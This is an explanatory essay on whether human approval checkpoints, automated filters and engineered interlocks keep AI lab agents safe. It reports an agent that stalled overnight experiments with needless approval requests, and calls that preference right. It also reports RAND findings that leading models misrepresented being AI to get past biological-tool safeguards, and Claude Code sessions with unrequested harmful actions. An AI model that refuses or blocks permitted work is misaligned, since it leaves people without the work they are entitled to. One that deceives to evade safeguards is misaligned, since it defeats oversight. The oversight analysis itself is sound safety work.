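The case for mandatory checkpoints depends on people usually refusing to approve harmful actions. Psychologists have tested versions of this assumption since the 1940s, mostly on people watching radar screens, gauges and autopilots. Companies that sell AI agents can now also count how often users refuse an action. The evidence suggests that checkpoints work poorly when someone must approve every step, and better when a person has only a few substantial decisions to make and time to think about them.

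### What an approver needs

*Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?* argues that an approver needs evidence, time, a real alternative and the power to refuse. The approver also needs enough competence to understand the evidence.

Suppose Genentech's agent had asked permission before it retried in the foaming well. Almost anyone would have approved a message such as "fluid error, retry with new settings?", because it leaves out the foam. To catch the error, the approver would have needed a picture of the well, a minute to look at it, and enough experience with protein solutions to know what a retry would do. They would also have needed an alternative, such as a clean well, and enough standing to refuse even though a colleague might lose the night's run.

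If each of these five requirements held 90% of the time, independently of the others, all five would hold only 59% of the time. In practice they probably fail together, which raises that figure but concentrates the failures in the early hours of the morning, when the approver is half awake and the sample is spoiling. At the University of Washington's qPCR checkpoint, the researcher avoids most of these problems by having to answer only one question, about a curve that they know how to read.

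### The ironies of automation

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge examined what human operators still do once machines control a chemical process or an aircraft. Designers automate partly because they think operators are unreliable, yet they leave operators the tasks the designers don't know how to automate. The operator also has to check that the automation is working and take over when it isn't.

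Bainbridge thought people were badly suited to monitoring automated systems. She cited research showing that even a highly motivated person cannot effectively watch a display for more than about half an hour when little happens on it. Plant managers had tried to enforce attention by making operators keep a log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are, and clicking "approve" takes less work than writing a number.

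Taking over is also hard because operators keep their skill by using it, and someone who only watches gets no practice until something unusual goes wrong, which is when the job is hardest. So the more reliable the automation, the more training the operator may need. Bainbridge also noticed that if a computer makes decisions because it is better or faster at them than a person, the person cannot check each one as it happens and can only judge whether the outcome looks acceptable. A chemist approving a recipe that an AI agent drew from hundreds of papers is in much the same position.

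Her paper presents no experiment, but experimenters have measured several of the effects its argument depends on. Norman Mackworth wanted to know why wartime radar operators missed signals late in their watches. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), he had volunteers watch a pointer that moved round a blank dial in equal steps, one each second, and press a key whenever it made a double step. They missed about 15% of the double steps in the first half hour and more than a quarter in each later half hour of a two-hour session.

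An approver is prompted to check each request, and so doesn't have to watch a dial. But harmful requests should be rare, and rarity alone makes people miss things. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people looked for tools in cluttered images resembling X-rayed luggage. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did.

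A separate problem is automation bias, the tendency to accept what an automated system suggests and to overlook what it fails to report. The EU's AI Act names it as something that overseers of high-risk systems should be able to guard against. *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) measured both tendencies in students who performed simulated flight tasks while watching a set of gauges. Half of the students also had an automated aid that announced events. When the aid failed to announce an event, students using it responded 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students who faced the same events without an aid. When the aid recommended something that the gauges contradicted, students followed it in about two-thirds of cases, although they knew that the gauges were always right.

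Wrong suggestions can mislead experts as well as students, though experience helps a good deal. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, showed 27 radiologists mammograms with a suggested rating that supposedly came from an AI system. The most experienced readers gave the correct rating 82% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%.

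The findings cited here are among the larger effects. *Automation Bias: A Systematic Review* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2012) pooled results on medical decision software and found that wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) found that people with two other tasks to do often missed failures in a consistently reliable automated system, but people who only had to monitor it did well. Skitka's group later found that holding people accountable for their accuracy reduced errors, but assigning two people to the job instead of one did not, so requiring a second signature may not fix a weak checkpoint.

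### How often users refuse an AI agent

The best recent evidence comes from programming. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing and running software, has a manual mode in which it asks the user for permission before it acts. Each of these prompts is a human checkpoint, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of them.

That approval rate is weak evidence of inattention, because an attentive user would also approve nearly all the commands if nearly all were harmless. To find out whether people were reading the prompts, Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor and gave them a coding task. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the response. Nothing dangerous ran, whatever the tester clicked. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the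 command.

They also stopped a smaller share of the dangerous commands as the session went on, from about 17% early to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Some of this drop may be because people who click without reading reach their fiftieth prompt sooner, so they make up more of the later group. Still, the decline is consistent with Mackworth's results, and even 17% is poor.

Anthropic ran the same 1,053 commands through the automated classifier that it was about to use in place of user approval, and the classifier blocked 937 of them, or 89%. It blocked 800 that the testers had approved, and the testers caught six that it missed. Using both would therefore have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, so human review at this approval rate would have added about half a percentage point to what the classifier blocked alone.

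Anthropic sells the product and had already decided to retire the prompts, so the comparison deserves some suspicion. The testers also worked in a practice environment, where a bad approval could not harm anything they owned. A scientist protecting a year's samples would presumably read more carefully. On the other hand, the testers knew they were being evaluated, which normally makes people more careful, and Anthropic chose plainly dangerous commands. I expect a real laboratory to do better than 13.6%, but it would have to do several times better before requiring approval for every step looked like a serious safeguard.

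Data from real use provide weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged for review, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those under the classifier. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, and a model did the grading.

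Users also bypass checkpoints that interrupt them too often. According to Anthropic, 62% had bypassed permissions entirely or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can change almost anything on a computer. The Decoder reported that in an earlier Anthropic study, with data up to January 2026, new users let the agent proceed without approvals in about 20% of sessions. A summary of the study on jc-aiwiki puts the share at more than 40% for people with at least 750 sessions. The rate at which users interrupted the agent also rose with experience, from 5% to about 9%. Experienced users seem to stop approving each step and instead watch for trouble, which may be a better use of their attention. But this requires someone to be watching, so it doesn't help in a laboratory that runs unattended.

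People respond differently when asked to approve a whole plan. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval. Many of those rejections must be about taste or efficiency rather than danger, but users who reject that many plans are at least reading them. The laboratory equivalent is approving a procedure before the run, when no materials are spoiling and the approver can see the whole experiment.

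These figures don't carry over directly to instruments. The prompt a programmer sees shows the full command, and the classifier does well because the danger is visible in the text. Neither a person nor a classifier could have detected the foam at Genentech by reading a retry command. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to working systems.

### The QuEra laser

QuEra's pilot shows how a checkpoint can delay work when nobody is there to respond. The company's quantum computers control atoms with lasers that, according to noze, must hold their frequency to roughly one part in a trillion. Temperature, vibration and pressure constantly shift the frequency, and layers of feedback correct it. When the feedback fails, the laser loses its lock and the machine stops. Recovery took an expert 5 to 10 minutes at the bench, and if the lock broke at night, the expert had to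 drive in first.

The job is hard because when the laser is at a wrong frequency, turning a control back to its old position does not restore the right one. Someone has to push a coarse control past a threshold and then ease it back to reach the right frequency. Four QuEra specialists had written a script that copied the expert's sequence. It worked about 58% of the time and took around 150 seconds, according to both noze and Digital Trends. Both also say the script took months to write, but QuEra, which should know its own staff's time better, says it took two to three weeks.

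The company then had Claude work on the problem using a test laser. Noze describes four instances of the model working in turn. One proposed an improvement, one wrote it into the script, one ran the script on the laser, and one read the log and decided what to change. After hundreds of passes overnight, recovery took about six seconds and succeeded 96% of the time. The main improvement was replacing the fixed sequence with a decision tree that reads the instruments first and moves only the controls that need to move.

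In the final test, the new script recovered the laser in 695 of 700 trials. Easy cases took 0.9 to 5.4 seconds, and the hardest took 10 to 14. QuEra attributes all five failures to one condition of the test equipment and says the laser was back on target before the next trial. During the pilot, in a laboratory where people were walking around, the laser also lost its proper frequency 43 times on its own and recovered automatically each time.

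The rise from 58% to 99.3% compares two scripts. The company reports the expert's recovery time but no success rate, and it did not test whether an expert would have stopped an agent's mistakes. Claude was not running when the script was scored. The Quantum Insider's *QuEra Uses Anthropic AI Agent to Automate Critical Quantum Computer Process* notes that engineers could inspect and validate the finished program. That inspection is a good checkpoint because the engineers had a readable program, 700 results and as much time as they wanted to decide.

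QuEra (2026) says in a press release that engineers reviewed every step during development, but the agent also ran experiments overnight with nobody there. Both can be true only if engineers did much of the reviewing afterwards, when they could still reject a bad result but it was too late to prevent a bad action.

Claude often stopped before an action it judged even slightly risky and waited for a person to approve it, so some overnight experiments sat paused until morning. QuEra's team told Anthropic that they preferred too much caution to too little. That seems right for their equipment, since a paused laser harms nobody, but a reaction paused with the heater on might cause harm. Equipment therefore needs a safe state to wait in if a request for approval can go unanswered.

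The agent also chose which actions to refer to a person. It asked too often, which left experiments stalled overnight. If an agent asked too rarely, no stalled experiment would reveal the error, because nobody would see the questions it didn't ask. A team that finds its experiments stalled several mornings in a row has the same reason as Claude Code's users to turn the questions off.

Approving each step was never practical for tuning, which adjusts the feedback settings to make the lock steadier. Noze counts 363 experiments in 16 unattended hours, or one every two to three minutes. Instead, the system detected and reversed any setting that dropped the lock. QuEra reports that no setting threw the laser to a wrong frequency in about 12,500 evaluations. The tuned laser never lost its lock in a 19-hour test, though it had previously done so 1.6 times an hour. This approach works because a bad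 laser setting can be undone, unlike adding a wrong reagent to a tube.

### Reviewing every action or only some

If reviewers' attention is limited, a laboratory might do better to have them check fewer decisions. In an illustrative case, an agent takes 2,000 actions a day, two of them harmful. A tired reviewer who checks every action catches 60% of the harmful ones, so an average of 0.8 a day get through.

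Now suppose that a filter flags suspicious actions and the reviewer sees only those. The filter flags 90% of the harmful actions, and the reviewer, with more time for each, catches 95% of the ones flagged:

harmful actions that pass = 2 × (1 − 0.90 × 0.95) = 0.29 a day

With the filter, the reviewer sees far fewer actions and lets through about a third as much harm. Reviewing 2,000 actions at 15 seconds each takes more than eight hours. If the filter flags only 100, the reviewer can spend five minutes on each in the same time. Harmful actions also make up a larger share of what the reviewer sees, which should make them easier to catch if Wolfe's result for luggage holds for laboratory requests.

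The advantage reverses if the filter is poor. Reviewing just the flagged actions is better only when the filter flags more than about 63% of the harmful actions (0.60 / 0.95). This threshold depends heavily on the 0.60, which is the share of harmful actions caught by a reviewer who checks every action.

| Reviewer of every action catches | Harmful actions that pass each day | Flags must cover more than |
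|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.20 | 95% |
| 60% | 0.80 | 63% |
| 17%, as Anthropic's testers did early in a session | 1.66 | 18% |
| 5%, as they did after 50 or more prompts | 1.90 | 5% |

Almost any filter is an improvement when the reviewers are like Anthropic's testers, but a filter has to be nearly perfect to be worth using with an alert reviewer.

A filter can also flag too many actions. If it flags half of them, the reviewer is soon as tired as before. If the reviewer then catches only 60% of the harmful actions flagged, 0.92 harmful actions pass each day, more than with no filter. QuEra's agent was closer to this extreme, since it made many requests over slight risks.

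If every flagged action were blocked, 0.2 harmful actions a day would get through, fewer than the 0.29 that get through when a person reviews the flagged actions, because the reviewer sometimes approves a harmful one. In this model, the reviewer helps productivity by releasing harmless actions that the filter stopped by mistake. A laboratory that blocked them all might get little done. To improve safety, the reviewer would have to notice something that the filter cannot.

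### Hazards that nobody listed

Defenders of human oversight reply that people notice problems that filters miss because nobody thought to list them. A technician can smell solvent, hear a pump straining or feel uneasy about a run without being able to say why.

The arithmetic gives the reply real support, because a few severe hazards are enough to change the answer. Suppose that the 10% of harmful actions that the filter misses are each ten times as damaging as the rest. If an ordinary harmful action counts as one unit of damage, the reviewer of everything now lets through 1.52 units a day, and the reviewer of flagged actions lets through 2.09. Full review lets through less damage as long as the reviewer catches more than about 45% of the harmful actions, including unlisted ones. Anthropic's testers caught a far smaller share of obviously dangerous commands, but they were reading text, and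 the claim is about people who can see and smell the equipment.

The evidence for that claim is mostly field observation and stories. Shoshana Zuboff's *In the Age of the Smart Machine* (1988) describes pulp-mill workers who judged the process by touch and smell, and who felt they had lost control of it when computers moved them into a control room. In *Sources of Power* (1998), the psychologist Gary Klein tells of a fire commander who ordered his crew out of a house because the fire was too hot and too quiet for its apparent size. The floor collapsed soon afterwards because the fire was in the basement. The commander attributed his decision to a sixth sense.

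Such cases show that the ability exists, but not how often it works, because nobody writes up the times an uneasy commander left a safe building or an untroubled one stayed in a dangerous one. Klein later wrote *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) with Daniel Kahneman, a well-known sceptic about expert intuition. They agreed that a hunch deserves trust when the surroundings give regular cues and the person has had enough practice, with feedback, to learn them. A technician who has run the same centrifuge for ten years probably meets these conditions for that centrifuge, but someone overseeing an agent that tries a new procedure every night has much less chance to learn what normal operation is like.

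Smell warns people of some dangerous gases but not others. Gas companies add an odorant to natural gas because people reliably notice it, which is good evidence that smell can alert people to a leak. But nitrogen, which can suffocate people in a laboratory, has no smell, and hydrogen sulphide deadens the sense of smell at dangerous concentrations.

The MHS pilots give two better-documented examples of people seeing what the agent could not. Genentech's researchers recognised foam and stepped in after the agent had already made it worse. QuEra's laser specialist stopped the agent from pursuing false leads. Neither account mentions a smell or a sound. In both cases, the people were experts working closely with the system who stepped in because they understood the physics, and no rule had set in advance when they should do so.

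A person who approves requests by phone from home cannot smell anything in the room, so a rule that required only approval would not provide this benefit. A regulator would have to require someone in or near the room, which would mean paying for a night shift and exposing that person to possible leaks and fires.

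## Protections that work without a watching person

Engineered protections are the usual alternative to paying for a night shift, and for some processes they are the only option. *Safe-SDL* (2026), a safety framework for self-driving laboratories by Zihan Zhang, Haohui Que and colleagues, gives the example of flash Joule heating, which heats a material above 3,000 kelvin within milliseconds. Even a person with a hand on the stop button would react far too late.

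The third premise of the case for regulation is that protections that work without a watching person miss things that people would catch. A laboratory can build these protections into the hardware, the driver, a simulation that runs before the hardware moves, the rules about who may authorise an action, and the decision whether to accept an experiment. A person approving requests would also miss many of the mistakes that these protections miss, but would catch some of them.

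### Interlocks, relief valves and stop buttons

The simplest interlock is a switch on a guard door, wired into the power circuit of a robot arm's motor. Opening the door breaks the circuit and stops the arm. No software lies between the switch and the motor, so an agent that misunderstands the situation cannot restart the arm by repeating its command. A thermal cut-out works in the same way, with its own temperature sensor.

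Some protective devices need no electricity. A pressure vessel may have a rupture disk, a thin plate that bursts at a set pressure, or a spring-loaded relief valve. *Safe-SDL* recommends these devices for high-pressure synthesis because they still work after the whole control system has failed. The designer can also reduce the hazard itself, for instance by limiting the amount of reagent so that the vessel would survive a complete loss of cooling.

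Each of these devices responds to one condition. A door switch cannot detect the wrong liquid, and a detector for one gas may miss another. Engineers size a relief valve for the worst reaction they expect in the vessel, which is manageable to calculate when a factory runs the same reaction every day. An AI agent may change the recipe every night, so the valve has to handle the worst reaction the agent could produce from the materials it can reach.

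An emergency stop needs somebody to press it, so it does nothing in an empty room. It can also make things worse if it cuts the power to a cooling pump as well as a heater. Designers therefore choose parts that fail safely, such as a gas valve that a spring closes when the power goes off. Functional safety, the discipline that sets reliability targets for such parts, is much older than AI agents.

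### Limits in the driver

An operating limit in the driver blocks any single command that exceeds it. A pump limited to 10 millilitres per transfer will reject a command for 11. But it will accept two commands for 10, so the limit does not prevent the double dose that a faulty sensor can cause. To prevent that, the driver has to track how much the vessel already contains and limit the total.

A limit can also fail because the person or agent who wrote it made a mistake, and the problem is worse when one agent both writes the limit and operates the device. Suppose an agent misreads a manual, sets the maximum pressure at 50 bar instead of 5, and later operates the same device. Its commands may then repeat the mistake, and the limit won't block them. Laboratories can guard against this with little effort. Someone who did not write the limit can compare it with the manual, then send the device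 a forbidden command, with the vessel empty, to check that the device rejects it. This check requires a person, but only once per device and during working hours.

### Safe-SDL's formal conditions

A limit on one quantity does not account for how the process is changing. A reactor at 79 °C is within a limit of 80 °C, but if it is warming by 5 °C a minute, it will reach that limit in 12 seconds. *Safe-SDL* uses control theory to deal with this.

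The framework describes the laboratory at any moment by a list of numbers, x, which includes temperatures, pressures, arm positions, stocks of material and progress through the procedure. Engineers turn each rule into a function c(x) that must not rise above zero. For a limit of 80 °C, c(x) is the temperature minus 80. The laboratory is inside its permitted region when every rule holds:

c₁(x) ≤ 0, c₂(x) ≤ 0, …, cₘ(x) ≤ 0

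This region is called the operational design domain, a term from self-driving cars, where it means the conditions the makers designed the car to drive in.

A second function, h(x), measures the distance from danger. It is positive inside the safe region, zero at the edge and negative outside. The controller has to maintain this condition:

rate of change of h ≥ −γ × h

Here γ is a positive constant that an engineer chooses. If h is 80 minus the temperature in °C and γ is 0.1 per minute, the temperature may rise by up to 2 °C a minute at 60 °C, by 0.2 °C a minute at 78 °C, and not at all at 80 °C. A larger γ allows the temperature to approach the limit faster, but the rise must then slow more sharply near the limit.

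When the agent's command would break the condition, the controller replaces it with the nearest command that would not:

minimise (command sent − command requested)², subject to the condition on every h

A request to heat by 5 °C a minute at 60 °C therefore becomes 2 °C a minute. This is less disruptive than a refusal, but it changes the experiment. An agent that does not learn of the change will attribute the result to the wrong heating rate.

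The guarantee holds only where some available command satisfies the condition. If a reaction heats itself by 4 °C a minute and the vessel's cooling can remove only 2 °C a minute, the temperature will rise by 2 °C a minute even with the cooling at full power. At 70 °C the condition allows a rise of only 1 °C a minute, so no command can satisfy it. An engineer who knew this would define a smaller safe region, so that the vessel never reached 70 °C with that mixture inside. But perhaps nobody knows how much heat a new reaction gives off.

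Around this controller, *Safe-SDL* puts a procedure called CRUTD, after its first five steps. Its main example is an agent that wants to add a catalyst to a reactor:

1. Create: the agent submits a request, and the system logs it with the agent's reasons. Here the agent asks to add all the catalyst at once.
2. Read: the system locks the reactor so that no other program can use it, and records the sensor readings.
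3. Undergo: a digital twin simulates the whole path from the present state to the requested one. It predicts a spike to 300 °C.
4. Test: a small, trusted program called the safety kernel compares the simulated path with every rule. It rejects the request. The agent then proposes adding the catalyst drop by drop over 30 minutes, and this version passes.
5. Do: the hardware carries out the command while sensors compare events with the prediction. A large difference aborts the run.

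The last step confirms that the reactor reached the intended state and then releases the lock. The procedure imitates database transactions, which ensure that a failed bank transfer leaves both accounts unchanged. Chemical steps can rarely be undone in this way. If a run aborts halfway through adding a catalyst, the software can restore its records, but the half already added stays in the flask.

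The logic is sound, but *Safe-SDL* reports no experiments of its own, and a closing note leaves "empirical deployment results" to future versions. It cites LabSafety Bench, whose scores show that models overlook hazards. Those scores are a reason to want protections, but they aren't evidence that these ones work. The paper presents the catalyst case as a documented intervention in a laboratory using UniLabOS, an operating system for laboratories, but doesn't name the reaction or give a measured temperature. Que and Junhan Chang, who co-wrote *Safe-SDL*, also worked on UniLabOS.

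The paper also lists kinds of incidents in self-driving laboratories, including reactions that overheated under conditions an AI had recommended and misidentified materials that led to incompatible combinations of reagents. These would be direct evidence for the first premise, that agents' errors cause physical harm, but the paper doesn't say where or when any of them happened, or how many there were. A regulator could therefore treat the list only as a reason to investigate.

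*Safe-SDL* would let a laboratory give its agent more freedom after a run of operations without an incident, typically hundreds. That is too few to rule out rare accidents. Even after 300 operations without an incident, the true incident rate could still be 1 in 100, at the usual 95% confidence level.

### Rehearsing the run in simulation

Google's tests of VERID, the digital-twin system in *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories*, show better what a pre-execution check catches, because the researchers then ran the commands on real equipment. The agent used a preview version of Google's Gemini 4 Argon model, and the liquids were water and food colouring.

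In one experiment, the agent planned to lower eight pipette tips into a trough at once. The tips span at least 72.0 millimetres and the trough is 71.2 millimetres long, so the simulator rejected the plan, and the agent switched to seven tips. Few people approving the plan would have spotted a difference of less than a millimetre.

The seven-tip version passed the check and ran, but readings from the eighth tip were 28–47% lower than those from the others. The agent stopped and designed a test in which a different tip stayed dry during the mixing, and the low reading moved to that tip. The seven mixing tips had kept a film of concentrated dye on their inner walls, which added about 41% to what they delivered next. The eighth tip had been accurate. The agent's correction had passed the simulator's check but introduced an error that the simulator could not represent.

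In another experiment, the agent had to dilute four dyes by half, eleven times in a row. For three of the dyes, each step reduced the concentration by a factor of only 1.4 to 1.5. If the factor were 1.45 at every step, the last well would be about 34 times too concentrated (2¹¹ ÷ 1.45¹¹), which would matter a great deal if the dye were a drug. The agent noticed the discrepancy and attributed it to poor mixing. A human operator then watched video of the wells and saw that the tips were working at the bottom, where dense dye collected and the floor of the well partly blocked them. With the tips higher and a different mixing motion, the factor rose to between 1.92 and 1.99.

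VERID's simulator missed both errors because it tracks volumes, tips, positions and time, but does not model how liquids layer or cling to plastic. A checkpoint before the run would probably have missed them too, since neither was visible in the plan. The operator helped by reviewing a finished run, which someone could do just as well the next morning. VERID's designers also describe rules against combining incompatible chemicals, but those rules did not apply to water and food colouring.

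More detailed simulations can predict heat and flow. *Safe-SDL* recommends them for risky operations, along with cautious assumptions about heat when a reaction is new. This is sensible, but the simulations are least accurate for new kinds of experiments, which are largely why laboratories want agents.

### Letting the agent propose and the laboratory decide

Authorisation rules separate the program that proposes an action from the program that carries it out. The best-documented example comes from the University of Toronto, where Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues connected an agent built on Claude Opus 5 to a liquid chromatography–mass spectrometry (LC–MS) instrument, which separates a mixture and identifies its components by their mass (*Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*, 2026).

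The agent had to find which oxidising chemical, and how much, best turned a simple starting material into an azo dye. It proposed 24 combinations and four controls. The researchers reviewed the design and prepared all 28 samples by hand, so the agent controlled only the measurement and its interpretation.

Before the measurements began, the agent drafted limits covering the objective, the instrument method, the volume and number of injections (each injection is one measurement of one sample), and the samples it could use. A researcher had to approve these limits once and separately switch on the agent's permission to act. After that, the agent could submit measurements without further approval, but it could reach the instrument only through software that checked every request. The program running the agent compared each request with the approved limits. The database service confirmed that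 the sample existed and belonged to the project. A service on the instrument's own computer checked that the method was on an approved list, that nobody else was using the instrument, and that the queue had room.

On the real instrument, the agent made 465 tool calls, and the checks refused or deferred 12 of them:

| What the check found | Requests |
|---|---|
| The same call repeated | 3 |
| The sample was already in the queue | 3 |
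| The campaign already existed | 2 |
| Somebody else was using the instrument | 2 |
| The researcher had not yet switched on the agent's permission | 1 |
| The queue was full | 1 |

Eight of the twelve refusals stopped the agent from doing something twice. This is encouraging, because repetition was also the problem in Genentech's foaming well, and here ordinary software caught it with no chemistry built in. The agent adjusted after each refusal. In the longest stretch without a message from a researcher, almost eight and a half hours, the agent submitted 13 samples and analysed 16 results.

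None of the twelve requests was dangerous, though. The worst likely outcome was a wasted sample or lost instrument time. The agent never asked for an unapproved method, so the check that refuses such methods was never triggered. Nobody used the emergency stop, which only blocks new requests and lets an injection already under way finish. The campaign shows that the checks can keep an agent within its permissions during routine work, but not how they would perform in an emergency.

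The clearest weakness was that a person could raise the limit outside the approval step. About 20 minutes after approving a limit of 20 injections, the researcher decided to have every sample measured and raised the limit to 30. The interface had no way to amend an approved campaign, so the change went straight into the campaign's record. The campaign used exactly 20 injections, so the original limit would have been enough. Another 12 injections took place outside the campaign and did not count towards either limit.

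This caused no harm, and the researcher was entitled to change the plan. But if a laboratory gives people no proper way to change a limit, they will work around it, and an intruder or an agent might later find the same workaround. The location of the checks also matters. Nine of the twelve refusals came from the program that ran the agent, and three came from the instrument's computer. Someone who took over the agent's server could disable the checks in that program but would still face those on the instrument's computer.

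Liu and colleagues also tested, in simulation, how well the agent chose samples when it could not measure them all. They used the same software but replaced the instrument with a program that returned the stored measurement for each sample the agent selected. In 23 campaigns, the agent typically reached the best sample at about its seventh injection, compared with an average of 14.5 for a random order. When it was allowed eight or more injections, it always identified the best sample.

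This test measured scientific judgement more than safety, but it suggested that a limit can change how an agent behaves well before the agent reaches it. In the one campaign that allowed 28 injections, enough for the whole plate, the agent worked through the samples in order and reached the best one only at its 21st injection. A generous limit on a hazardous material might likewise lead an agent to use more of it than the task needs.

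Liu and colleagues say that their checks are operational and do not judge whether an experiment is chemically hazardous. They suggest adding a check by a chemical-safety agent before a person approves the limits. This could help if the new agent does not overlook the same problems as the first.

### Two permitted reagents that must not meet

A laboratory may have good reasons to let an agent use both hydrochloric acid and sodium hypochlorite, the active ingredient of bleach and one of the reagents in the Toronto experiment. If the two mix, they release chlorine, a poisonous gas.

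Suppose that the agent may transfer up to 50 millilitres of either. It flushes a tube with bleach in the evening and rinses another with acid at midnight, and both tubes drain into the same waste bottle. Every command was within its limit. A compatibility rule can forbid the combination, and in *Safe-SDL*'s notation it might look like this:

(amount of bleach in a vessel) × (amount of acid in the same vessel) ≤ 0

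Amounts cannot be negative, so the rule holds only if at least one amount is zero. Whether the rule prevents the accident depends on whether the software treats the waste bottle as a vessel.

| Protection | Both go into one flask | Both drain into one waste bottle |
|---|---|---|
| Volume limit in the driver | No effect | No effect |
| List of permitted reagents | No effect | No effect |
| Simulation of volumes | Objects only if the flask would overflow | Objects only if it tracks the bottle and the bottle would overflow |
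| Compatibility rule | Prevents it, if the labels are right | Prevents it only if the software tracks the waste |
| A chemist approving the plan | Would probably notice | Could easily miss it, since plans seldom mention waste |
| Separate waste bottles | No effect | Prevents it |
| Chlorine detector that stops the pumps | Limits the release | Limits the release |

People also mix incompatible waste in laboratories without AI, but an agent working at night may make the accident more likely, because it can run two unrelated procedures within hours of each other. It may also make the accident harder to stop, because nobody is there to leave the room and raise the alarm.

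Software has an advantage over the chemist because it can check every pair of reagents each time, if somebody has filled in the table. Twenty reagents make 190 possible pairs, and a hundred make 4,950. The chemist is better at catching dangerous pairs that nobody entered, and combinations that become dangerous only when hot or concentrated. But if a colleague refills the bleach bottle with acid, both the program and the chemist reading the plan will be wrong, because they rely on a record of what is in the bottle. The detector would still respond because it measures the gas itself.

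### An experiment that runs perfectly and should not have run

The protections so far mainly cover people and equipment, and do less for the experiment. *Safe-SDL* describes a synthesis in which an unwanted by-product had the same mass as the intended product, so the mass spectrometer could not distinguish them. The AI system mistook the step for a success, continued, and ended up with a complex mixture, even though nothing had exceeded a limit. The remedy was a second instrument that responds to a molecule's structure.

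A harder problem is an experiment that causes harm by succeeding. Suppose somebody asks an AI-run laboratory to make a dangerous biological material. The robot would transfer liquids, warm them and take measurements, as it does for harmless work. No arm would collide with anything and no temperature would exceed its limit, so the run could pass every protection described so far. Some would even help, since a pre-execution check that catches a missing step, as AutoDNA's did, could also repair a harmful procedure.

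*Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) quotes James Zou's commentary on AutoDNA: "Operational safety is not the same as biosecurity." Operational safety concerns whether a laboratory can carry out an experiment without an accident, while biosecurity concerns whether somebody could use the experiment or its products to do harm. Zou recommends experiment screening as the safeguard.

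Turner also quotes the synthetic biologist Julius Lucks, who worries that AutoDNA's users set up an operation and then cannot keep track of it. AutoDNA is notable for needing so few people, but Haibo Chen, one of its developers, conceded in reply that the laboratory would need a dedicated biosafety and biosecurity plan, including explicit human authorisation and the ability to monitor and pause experiments.

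This does not mean that such laboratories are dangerous today. Turner points out that AutoDNA's demonstrations involved only nucleic acids, not cells or animals. The AutoDNA paper does not show that a novice could use the system for dangerous work, or how much the system would help them.

### What screening would examine

A screener would first check which organisms, genetic sequences and chemicals the request involves, what the product could do, and whether the procedure fits the stated purpose. The screener would also confirm who the customer is, where they work, whether their institution has approved the research, and where the product will go. The screener also needs a record of earlier requests, because several harmless-looking orders may add up to something nobody would have approved as a whole.

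Part of this is easy to automate. A laboratory can rule out many dangerous experiments by stocking only harmless materials and limiting its AI agent to a list of them. *Safe-SDL* treats such lists as a second defence in case someone persuades the AI model to ignore its own restrictions. The more materials a laboratory allows, the more it has to rely on judging each request.

*Developing Guardrails for AI Biodesign Tools* (2024), from the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), proposed a similar protection for software that designs biological molecules. An automated screen would check a design tool's inputs and outputs, and reject risky cases or flag them for review. NTI also suggested attaching a signed record of the design process to each design, so that companies that make DNA could judge the customer's intent.

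A human checkpoint is probably most useful at the screening stage. Suppose a cloud laboratory receives 10,000 requests a year, one of them dangerous, and an automated screen flags 95% of dangerous requests and 1% of harmless ones. It would flag about 101 requests a year, or roughly two a week. Almost all would be false alarms, so the reviewer would still have to guard against dismissing them out of habit. But the reviewer could spend an hour on each, telephone the customer, and refuse the request before work began, without spoiling a sample.

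Cloud laboratories currently seem to know their customers fairly well. *no there are not hundreds of cloud labs in biology*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes Tessa Alexanian's description of getting started with one as closer to "establish a client relationship" than to opening an account and placing an order. The conversations involved in doing so work as an informal screen. A laboratory that replaced them with a web form, or with an interface for other people's AI agents, would need a formal screen instead.

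### Limiting agents' use of biological tools

Researchers have also tried to place controls earlier, in the specialised software biologists use to analyse and design molecules. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, found that the seven AI agents it tested could carry out initial interactions with such tools. This could reduce the expertise a user needs, though it falls well short of showing that an agent can design anything dangerous.

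In *Restricting AI Agent Use of Biological Tools*, also for RAND, Barkan, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) found that safeguards inside the tools were ineffective at blocking this kind of assistance from current agents, largely because several leading models hid or misrepresented the fact that they were AI systems. This is a strong reason not to build safeguards that rely on what an agent says about itself. A laboratory can instead refuse any request that lacks credentials it has issued to a known person.

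The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, draws a similar conclusion from this work in *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026). It says safeguards within single tools are unlikely to be enough. For higher-risk work, it suggests restricted access, extra authorisation, logging, human review, and screening by the companies that make DNA. It also advises developers to monitor an agent's whole sequence of actions, since the warning signs may be spread across many of them. The Forum's members would bear some of the cost of these measures, which makes the advice more credible, but sharing responsibility also suits companies that would prefer not to carry all of it.

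Screening and restricted access burden honest researchers. In Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), Steph Guerra of RAND proposes tiers of access, so that legitimate scientists can still reach the data with the most potential for misuse. Restricting what is public risks slowing research, according to the article. The burden would fall most heavily on people without a well-known institution, who may be honest but have less evidence to show a screener.

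A cloud laboratory can screen its customers and turn strangers away, but this screening doesn't cover a group that owns its robots and runs its own AI model. The group's suppliers of DNA and other materials may then be the only outsiders who can refuse to serve it.

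## How industrial automation came to run with fewer people watching

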